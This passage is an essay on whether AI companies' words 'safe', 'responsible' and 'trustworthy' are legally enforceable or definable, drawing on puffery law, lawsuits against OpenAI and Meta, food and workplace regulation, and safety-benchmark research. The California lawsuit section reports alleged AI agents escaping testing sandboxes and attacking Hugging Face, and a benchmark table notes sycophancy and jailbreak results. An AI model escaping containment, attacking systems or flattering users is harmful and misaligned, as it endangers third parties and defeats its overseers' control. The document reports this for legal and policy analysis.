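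Changes in opinion over several years are harder to interpret. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes, and that young adults had become more sceptical about how businesses use it. Companies promised to be responsible throughout this period, so the promises alone cannot explain both the improvement and the decline. Trust might have fallen further without the promises, but if the theory that they build trust is compatible with rising, falling and unchanged trust, it cannot explain why trust changed.

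Studies that follow readers for longer could test McGee's theory. Researchers could give one group a year of company statements that use "safe" and "responsible", and give another group the same statements with each word replaced by a description of the tests and limits behind it. The theory predicts that the first group would accept more and ask fewer questions. If both groups asked the same questions and supported the same decisions, the theory would be wrong about those readers. It could still be right about investors, legislators or the companies' own staff, whom almost none of these studies examined.

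## Can a court hold a company to the word "safe"?

American courts don't hold companies liable for puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. A café, for example, can advertise the best coffee in town without having to prove it. If "safe" is puffery when an AI company uses it, the company can gain approval by using the word without being legally liable for it.

A shareholder who sues for securities fraud has to show that the company made a false or misleading statement of fact that a reasonable investor would have cared about. The shareholder must also show that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it, and that relying on the statement led to a loss. Consumer laws usually require less, mainly a statement likely to mislead a reasonable customer. In a puffery defence, the company argues that its statement contained no fact that could be false,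 or that no reasonable person would have based a decision on it. If the judge agrees, that part of the case usually ends before the company has to hand over internal documents.

Lawsuits based on the statement "Safety is our top priority" have often failed. There is no agreed way to measure a company's priorities, and the phrase is so common that investors learn almost nothing from it. An accident does not prove the statement false, since a company can put safety first and still have one.

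### Tyres and a golf toy

In August 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres whose tread could peel off at speed, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers. American regulators linked the failures to more than 200 deaths. Shareholders sued Ford and Firestone's parent company, Bridgestone, and both cases reached the same federal appeals court.

Ford had described itself as "a worldwide leader in automotive safety" and said it had made quality "a top priority". In 2004 the court upheld the dismissal of the suit, saying that "All public companies praise their products and their objectives." A year later it took the same view of Bridgestone's general boasts. But Firestone had also said that "objective data" supported its belief that the tyres were safe, and the shareholders alleged that the company had data that contradicted this. The court let the claim based on that statement continue, because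 a court can check whether data exist and what they show.

A California consumer case went further. The "Golfing Gizmo" was a training aid with a golf ball on an elastic cord. On the packaging, its makers urged players to hit the ball with full power and promised, "COMPLETELY SAFE BALL WILL NOT HIT PLAYER". In 1967 Fred Hauter, a 13-year-old beginner, caught the cord with his club, and the ball struck his head and caused brain damage. The makers argued that the promise was only an opinion, but in *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975) the California Supreme Court held that it was a statement of fact and upheld judgment for Hauter.

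The word "safe" can be a factual claim about a simple product but puffery about a complicated one. A golf toy can injure its user in only a few ways, and the packaging named the main one. A buyer would learn much less from the words "completely safe" if they described a general-purpose chatbot.

Courts have also let some lawsuits over broader safety claims go forward. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its commitment to safety and its injury rates. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. In 2015 another judge let taxi companies sue Uber over the phrase "safest ride on the road", because customers could understand it as a claim about measurable risk.

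Uber also charged passengers a "Safe Rides Fee" of about a dollar. It settled a class action over the fee and renamed it a booking fee. Neither that settlement nor Massey's decided what "safe" meant or whether anyone had lied.

### The Federal Trade Commission wants evidence first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates American advertising, puts more of the burden on the advertiser. Under a policy it issued in 1984, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that a company called its product safe without enough evidence, without having to prove that the product is dangerous. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of testing and the harm a false claim could do. For health and safety claims, the FTC generally expects scientific evidence.

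The policy also exempts puffery, so someone still has to decide whether "safe" is an objective claim. In practice the FTC has challenged more specific claims. In 2024 it brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, over its claims about detecting weapons. The FTC cited a school where a student had got a seven-inch knife past the scanner and used it in a stabbing. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

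The same year, the Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Merely calling the product trustworthy would have given the attorney general no figure to investigate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled.

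### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its case relies on both what the company did and what it told people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins with the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

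The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public. As well as the word "safe", it cites assurances that OpenAI monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes", isolated environments that a model cannot get out of. These assurances are much easier to test than the word "safe". If hundreds of agents got out of a sandbox, it was not secure enough, and a company with robust monitoring should not need a victim to tell it what its agents did. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework.

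California is also suing OpenAI for public nuisance, which concerns danger to the community. That claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the company. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions. California's claims are still allegations, and OpenAI may be able to show that its statements were accurate when it made them.

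The state uses the undefined words as freely as the companies do. It calls OpenAI's tests "unsafe experiments" and argues that AI developers must work "safely, transparently, responsibly, and in accordance with law", though only the last of these four requirements gives a judge a rule to apply.

### Florida challenges the words themselves

In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (2026) has a section headed "Defendants Market ChatGPT as Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe", and the state argues that this marketing was deceptive. Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer and leave that customer worse off. Each wilful violation can cost a company up to $10,000.

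Some of the statements Florida challenges are much vaguer than others. OpenAI's website calls safety "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones" and describes it as core to the company's mission. This defines safety as an activity rather than a property of the product. OpenAI could be practising safety in this sense even if ChatGPT gave somebody lethal advice, so the advice would not make the statement false.

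According to Florida, OpenAI has also assured parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. This assurance is closer to the promise about the golf ball because it concerns a particular product and group of users. To dispute it, Florida cites the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide in those conversations, and that the free version has no age check. A judge could reasonably find that the mission statement is puffery and dismiss the challenge to it, but keep the claims about teenagers and about the adequacy of OpenAI's safety testing.

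Florida's evidence includes press reports and allegations from other people's lawsuits, which OpenAI can contest. The state could also win without any ruling on the words "safe", "responsible" or "trustworthy". PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims in the suit, and some, such as negligence, concern the product's design and testing. Searches as of December 2026 found no judgment on whether an AI company had deceived anyone by calling its product safe.

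OpenAI's old promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was more definite. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued over the company's move away from being a pure non-profit. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the change and considered it debatable whether the founders' emails and public statements amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read aloud from his diary. Florida quotes a 2017 line from it, "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict left open whether the promises were binding. The diary entry was still damaging because everyone involved knew what a non-profit was, whereas an entry doubting that the company was "responsible" would have started an argument about what the word meant.

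### The verdicts against Meta

The closest comparable case to reach a verdict involves social media. DW reported that in March 2026 a New Mexico jury agreed with the state that Meta had made false or misleading statements about child safety on its platforms. *Meta Ordered to Pay $375 Million in New Mexico Child Safety Case* (Agraz, 2026) reports that the jury counted 75,000 violations of consumer law and set a penalty of $5,000 for each. The state had argued that Meta reassured parents about safety while failing to deal with risks it knew about, such as contact between adults and underage users.

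On that argument, the jurors did not need a complete definition of "safe", because they could compare what Meta told parents with what it knew. This seriously weakens the idea that vagueness protects a company, since a general reassurance can mislead people if the speaker is hiding specific facts that contradict it. However, the jury also found that Meta had unfairly exploited children's inexperience, so the penalty was not for its statements alone. According to PBS, Meta's lawyers said the company discloses risks, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would appeal.

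A second New Mexico case concerned more specific statements. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that jurors found 26 wilful lies, on subjects including data privacy and an investigation of app developers. They counted 43,899,720 violations, which at $5,000 each would have cost Meta about $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge reduced this to $25 billion. The difference between the penalties in the two cases depends heavily on how the jurors counted violations, so we can't use it to work out how much more a precise lie costs than a vague one.

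### The legal advantage of saying little

A lawyer checking an AI company's announcement has good reason to delete the numbers. "Our monitoring catches 99 per cent of escape attempts" could be expensive if the true figure is 90, while "We are committed to safety" will probably never cost the company anything. The law therefore encourages the kind of vagueness that lets an ideograph cover many different acts. Some of the vague language in AI companies' documents may come from fear of lawsuits rather than a plan to stretch a word later.

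The puffery defence is awkward for a company that has built its reputation on safety, because the company has to argue that no reasonable person would have relied on what it said. In *The Great American Blow-Up* (1975), the advertising scholar Ivan Preston objected to the whole doctrine, arguing that sellers would not use puffery if it didn't work. A court's finding of puffery is weak evidence that "safe" fails the test of acceptance, which requires an ideograph to move its audience, because judges often decide the point before anyone has gathered evidence about real listeners. They ask what a reasonable person would do, whereas McGee thought that people respond to ideographs without reflection. If he was right, some of the people the word influences most will have no legal claim.

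Candour can also create legal risk, because a company that warns of danger gives plaintiffs more to quote than one that only describes its work as responsible. In November 2026, four advocacy groups prepared a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with recent cyberattacks by AI agents and then turns to the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

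Companies can't always choose to say little, though, because SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and keep to it. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that one group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its latest model release, and that the company denied it. The law gave the two sides something specific to argue about. But because developers write their own frameworks, SB 53 also gives them a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can check whether a company monitored its agents continuously, but would find it much harder to prove that the company had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

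## Can the words be defined without losing their force?

Prosecutors could enforce a promise of safety much more easily if the law defined "safe". But a definition might weaken the word, because part of its appeal may be that each listener can decide what it means. Regulators of food, factories and advertising have dealt with this problem, and some of the words they defined have stayed popular.

### "Safe" food and "safe" factories

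American companies may add a new substance to food only if it is safe. The Food and Drug Administration's *§ 170.3 Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as "a reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that the substance does no harm when people use it as intended. It adds that nobody can establish absolute harmlessness. Assessors have to consider how much of the substance people will probably eat, which related substances they already eat, and what safety margin experts would normally require. The usual margin limits people to a hundredth of a dose that does not harm animals.

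An ingredient can also count as safe if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. For decades the FDA let companies reach that conclusion about their own ingredients without telling the agency, so a company could apply a demanding definition in private.

Under a clause Congress passed in 1958, an additive that causes cancer in people or animals does not count as safe, however little of it people eat. In January 2025 the FDA used this clause to withdraw its approval of the dye Red No. 3, because high doses had given male rats cancer. The dye failed the legal definition of "safe" even though the FDA said the available evidence did not support claims that it endangered people.

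None of this has turned "safe" into jargon. Shoppers who have never heard of the definition still want safe food, and campaigners who dislike an approved additive still say it isn't safe.

The word "safe" caused more trouble in factories. A 1970 law required the US labour secretary to set standards necessary or appropriate for "safe or healthful employment", but did not define "safe". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the law, assumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless proven otherwise. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had asked the public whether 1 was the lowest limit industry could manage, but not whether 10 was dangerous.

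In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk of harm, so "safe" does not mean "risk-free". OSHA had to find such a risk before it could act, and could not leave it to industry to prove that a safe level existed.

The justices did not say how large a significant risk is, and three of them wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times greater than the first, which left OSHA plenty of room for judgement.

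The fifth justice, William Rehnquist, objected to the law itself. He thought Congress had given the labour secretary no guidance on where to set the limit when no safe level was known, and so had handed over a decision that legislators should make.

In 1987 OSHA again set the limit at 1 part per million, this time with an estimate of the risk. Workers had waited nine more years for the same limit the court had rejected.

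The FDA and the justices agreed that nothing is free of risk, but they treated missing evidence in opposite ways. When nobody knows whether a chemical is harmful, a company can't use it as a new additive, but a regulator can't restrict low levels of it in factories. A law that required AI models to be "safe" would also have to specify who loses when the evidence is missing. For a new kind of model, this rule could matter more than how the law defines "safe".

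### "Organic" and "eco-friendly"

"Organic" is a good example of a word that still appealed to buyers after officials defined it. American farmers and certifiers followed various rules until Congress told the Department of Agriculture in 1990 to write national standards. The department's first draft, in 1997, left open whether organic food could be genetically engineered, irradiated or grown with sewage sludge. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and excluded all three practices. The final rules, which took full effect in October 2002, also ban most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers. Most farms need a certificate from an accredited inspector to use the word.

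According to the department, American sales of organic food rose from about $3.6 billion in 1997 to about $21 billion in 2008. Defining the word clearly did not end its appeal. The definition may not have increased that appeal either, because sales were already growing by around a fifth each year in the 1990s.

The official definition of "organic" covers how farmers produce food, not how the food affects the people who eat it. When the agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, announced the rules in 2000, he called the label a marketing tool and said it was not a statement about food safety. Many shoppers buy organic food because they think it is healthier, so part of the word's appeal still comes from a meaning the government declined to give it. Some farmers still dispute the definition, and since 2018 they have used an additional label because the official rules allow vegetables grown without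 soil.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) restricts who may use terms such as "green" and "eco-friendly" without defining them. A company that makes such a claim to consumers must be able to show "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the claim. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) lists three ways to do this: the EU's own ecolabel, an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel, or top performance under another EU law, such as the rules on energy labels.

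A company without such proof can still make a specific claim. It may write that all the energy used to make its packaging came from renewable sources, if that is true, but it may not write only "climate-friendly packaging". The explanation must be clear, prominent and in the same place as the claim, not just on a page elsewhere on the company's website.

The rules have applied since 27 September 2026, and Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, describes them as stricter and more prescriptive than the old ones. Before then, three in four products on the EU market carried a green claim, and more than half of these claims were vague, misleading or unfounded, according to the campaign group European Environmental Bureau's statement *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*,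 warned that companies would have no clear way of proving their claims. That is too strong for general words like "green", since an ecolabel counts as proof, but the directive offers no similar procedure for specific claims. After ten weeks, it is too early to say whether "eco-friendly" will mean more to shoppers now that fewer companies can use it.

A separate definition can help protect a word, as it does for "organic" in the EU. The European Commission says food companies may keep using "organic", "bio" and "eco", which could otherwise count as general green claims, if they follow the EU's organic farming rules.

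Several of the directive's rules would be awkward for AI companies if legislators copied them. A company may not make a green claim about its whole business when only one part deserves it. Under that rule, an AI developer could not cite precautions against three dangers as grounds for calling all of its work safe. Companies may not present a legal requirement for all competing products as a special feature of their own. A promise about future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert has to check progress regularly. Anthropic's published roadmap of safety goals would not meet that standard, because Anthropic grades its own progress.

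The directive also mentions "responsible". A company can't justify using the word by its environmental performance alone, because "responsible" also suggests good social conduct, such as fair wages and respect for human rights. The directive doesn't name any certificate that would be enough to justify it.

Its rules on labels might apply directly to some AI products. A voluntary "trust mark" that promotes a product by its social characteristics must come from a public authority or be based on independent certification. Equal treatment is one of these characteristics, so a private "trustworthy AI" seal that promised consumers fair decisions could plausibly fall under the rule, depending on how consumers understood the seal.

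### AI safety as the prevention of harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems. Many researchers would say they already accept this definition. An influential 2016 paper co-written by Dario Amodei described the field in terms of "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by poor design.

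Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers often act as if they held a narrower view. Some treat AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes by future systems, which makes bias, privacy and misinformation peripheral. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. That leaves out work that does not use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, or proposals to license the largest models.

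They recommend the broad definition for two reasons. It explains what the accepted parts of the field have in common, and they think it would lead to less harm. Most technical research on safety uses existing models and doesn't apply only to catastrophes. A language model can produce hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because it learned from texts containing both. If the field separated the two problems, researchers would miss the connection.

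The definition does exclude some things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count questions about legitimate power as part of AI ethics, but not usually as part of AI safety. For example, if a government let an algorithm decide who receives welfare payments, citizens could ask whether the government had any right to hand over the decision, even if the algorithm never made a mistake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave out research on compensating people after a harm and on using AI to make life better.

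If people adopted this definition, AI companies would no longer have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, the two kinds of researchers would publish in the same places, and politicians who wanted advice on AI safety would hear from both. Researchers on bias would therefore get a share of the money and influence that the word "safety" attracts.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. This assumes that funders can tell which projects prevent the most harm. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that research on existing systems is much easier to assess than research on future ones. If so, funders may favour work with visible results over work to prevent a disaster that has never happened, and a field reserved for catastrophes could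 be a sensible protection against this bias.

This definition of safety research also depends entirely on a project's aim. Two teams could run the same experiment, and only the one that wanted to prevent harm would be doing safety research. That may be acceptable for a university department, but a company can always say it had good intentions.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues wanted a definition that did not depend on intentions. Larger AI models tend to do better on almost every test, so a "safety" score can rise just because a model is more capable. This makes safetywashing easy. The project came from the Center for AI Safety, which later organised the statement against Anthropic.

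They first gave 26 chatbot models twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as a single score could, which was about 71 per cent. They adjusted the safety tests so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings, 0 no relationship, and −100 a reversed order.

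| Test | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; researchers also use it to study how people can supervise stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
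| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting users' tricks for getting past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

On around half of the safety tests, scores largely rose with capability. On others they did not, and on some of those the more capable models did worse. For example, more capable models scored higher on knowledge of moral norms but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

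Ren and colleagues conclude that "AI safety research" should mean work on goals that are measurably distinct from general capability. They ask anyone who designs a safety test to report its correlation with capability. They also criticise Google DeepMind for presenting one set of questions about bias as a safety measure. Scores on that set had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, and its designers had included it only for comparison with a harder set.

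The numbers are dated, since they describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3. They also show only that two rankings agreed, not why. The more capable models were often newer and may have had more safety training, so both scores could have risen for separate reasons. A test whose scores closely follow capability can also still measure something that protects people.

Suppose a developer trains a larger model, which makes fewer mistakes about medicine doses. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count this as safety research if the developer's aim was to prevent harm. Ren and colleagues would not, because larger models usually make fewer mistakes anyway. The difference doesn't matter to a patient, but it matters to a government that funds safety research, because the government would be paying the developer for work it was going to do anyway. Inaccuracy was the main reason Americans gave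 in the Civiqs survey for thinking AI unsafe, so Ren and colleagues' stricter definition leaves out much of what the public means by "safe".

### "Responsible" means "trustworthy", and the reverse

Researchers have made less progress in defining "responsible". *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024) reviewed 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that explicitly set out what "responsible AI" involves. Many others used the phrase interchangeably with "trustworthy AI" or "ethical AI".

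The choice of search terms makes the figure of five less striking. The terms included "trust", "ethic", "explain" and "privacy", but not "responsible", so many of the papers had no particular reason to define the word. Every paper also had to match "privacy", which may partly explain why privacy is so prominent in the results.

The five papers mostly offer lists. All of them include fairness, accountability and transparency, and one adds solidarity, dignity and social good. When Göllner and colleagues compared definitions of responsible, trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI, 24 per cent of the terms appeared in all four groups.

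They then wrote their own definition, in which responsible AI is "human-centered" and ensures users' trust through ethical decisions, which must be fair, accountable, unbiased and made "with good intentions". It must also explain its decisions, protect privacy and be secure. A developer could test whether a system leaks private data. But "trust" and "ethical" are as hard to define as "responsible", and requiring good intentions raises Metzinger's objection again, because a machine would have to mean well. Safety was among the terms that all four groups shared, but Göllner and colleagues merged it with security, and their final definition does not mention safety.

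The definition also makes responsibility depend on the user's reaction. A well-designed system that a cautious user distrusted would fail the definition because it had not ensured her trust, while a worse system might meet that requirement by charming her.

### A definition with a number in it

It would be possible to define "safe" much more exactly. Suppose that a legislature adopted this invented definition:

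> An AI model is safe if the chance that it contributes to an incident killing at least 50 people is below 1 in 10,000 per year.

This is about as strict as a definition in ordinary language can be. It resembles California's threshold for catastrophic risk, but adds a probability and applies to the word "safe" itself. Some familiar claims would then have a definite meaning:

| Claim | Meaning under the definition | How somebody could check it |
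|---|---|---|
| "Our model is safe" | The yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 | Compare the company's estimate with an independent one |
| "Our new model is safer than the last" | Its yearly chance is lower | Apply the same method to both models |
| "The world is safer with us in the race" | The total chance from all developers is lower than it would be without the company | Estimate what rivals would otherwise have done, which is very hard |
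| "We develop AI responsibly" | No change | The definition doesn't help |

A narrow definition of "safe" would exclude many harms. A model could discriminate against job applicants, help criminals empty bank accounts or give people a false idea of history and still count as safe.

The definition also gives some strange results for deaths. A model that causes a hundred accidents a year, each killing ten people, would count as safe because no single accident reaches 50 deaths, although it kills 1,000 people a year. A second model, which has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing one accident that kills 50 people and is otherwise harmless, would count as unsafe, although on average it would kill one person per century. A third, with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing a billion people, would also count as safe, although that averages 50,000 deaths a year.

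Legislators could remove the first problem by counting all the deaths in a year together. But a medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would then almost certainly be classed as unsafe, because some of its mistakes would be fatal, even if it saved many more people than it killed. Legislators would still have to decide whether lives saved should count, which is a moral question they can't settle by choosing a number.

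They would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each model or to all models combined. If a hundred models were each just under the limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 1 per cent a year and nearly 10 per cent over ten years. The public might not consider that combined risk safe, even though each model would count as safe.

The next difficulty would be measuring the risk. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that a model's risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, regulators would need about 30,000 years of use without an incident, or 300 years with a hundred equally risky models. They would instead have to break the risk into parts and estimate each one, as engineers do for reactors.

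For example, a company might put the chance that somebody seriously tries to use its model for a deadly attack in a given year at 10 per cent. It might then estimate a 2 per cent chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards, a 10 per cent chance that the model's help makes the attack possible, and a 20 per cent chance that the attack kills at least 50 people. Multiplying these gives 1 in 25,000, so the model counts as safe. A critic might accept the last two figures but put the chance of an attempt at 20 per cent and the chance of getting past the safeguards at 10 per cent. She would get 1 in 2,500, so the model would count as unsafe.

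This is a much better argument than one about whether the company is "responsible". The two sides know exactly where they disagree, and outside testers could attack the safeguards to see which side is closer to right. But nobody has good data on how many people will attempt such an attack, which affects the result as much as the safeguards do.

Someone also has to choose the limit and approve the estimate. If the company did both, it could meet the definition by choosing a lenient limit. With the same definition, the company would have much less control over the word if a legislature set the limit and a public agency checked the estimate.

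### What a definition does to a word's appeal

Defining a word sometimes makes it less appealing. American shoppers stopped paying extra for "natural" steak, on average, once they had read what the label officially meant. The invented definition of "safe" might have a similar effect. If a company advertised a less than 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to kill 50 people, most readers would be alarmed, even if the figure compared well with other risks. But "organic" kept its appeal after it was given a definition that 275,000 comments had helped to make stricter. A definition seems to harm a word mainly when it requires less than people had imagined.

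Defining a word can also pass its appeal to whoever controls the definition. Certified farmers can charge more because others may not call their food organic, and companies in Europe now need an ecolabel to use "green" without further explanation. Hegseth did something similar when he redefined "responsible AI" for the Pentagon's suppliers, although his was a persuasive definition that no independent body had to apply.

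A third possibility is that specialists use the definition while everyone else goes on using the word as before. This has happened to "safe" in food law, where Red No. 3 could fail the legal test even though the FDA had no good evidence that it endangered people.

The meaning of "safe" in AI will most likely split, and the split has already begun. Developers set thresholds and NIST's framework gives an engineering definition, while announcements use the word in its everyday sense. The food and benzene cases suggest that the two meanings can coexist for decades without making the everyday word less attractive. But a split makes glosslighting easier. The European rule on green claims offers a partial remedy, because it makes companies put the explanation next to the claim. Under a similar rule, an AI company could still call a model safe, but would have to say on the same page which dangers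 it had tested for and what it had found.

"Trustworthy" is more like "organic". Buyers can't inspect a farm or an AI model themselves, so the word is only as credible as the inspector behind it. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals raised trust in AI only among people who trusted the institution that issued them. If "trustworthy" had an official definition, much of its force would therefore depend on the certifier, and it would do little to reassure people who distrusted the certifier. The definition would also have to specify what the system can be trusted to do, as organic rules specify how farmers must grow food.

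The precedents offer little hope of a shared definition of "responsible". The EU's directive mentions the word only to say that environmental performance alone does not justify using it, and Göllner and colleagues could define it only by using "trust" and "ethical". An institution can still set the meaning for people who depend on it, as Hegseth did for his suppliers, but Texas and Anthropic can keep using the word in their own ways. To share a definition, they would all first have to agree on what AI developers owe everyone else.
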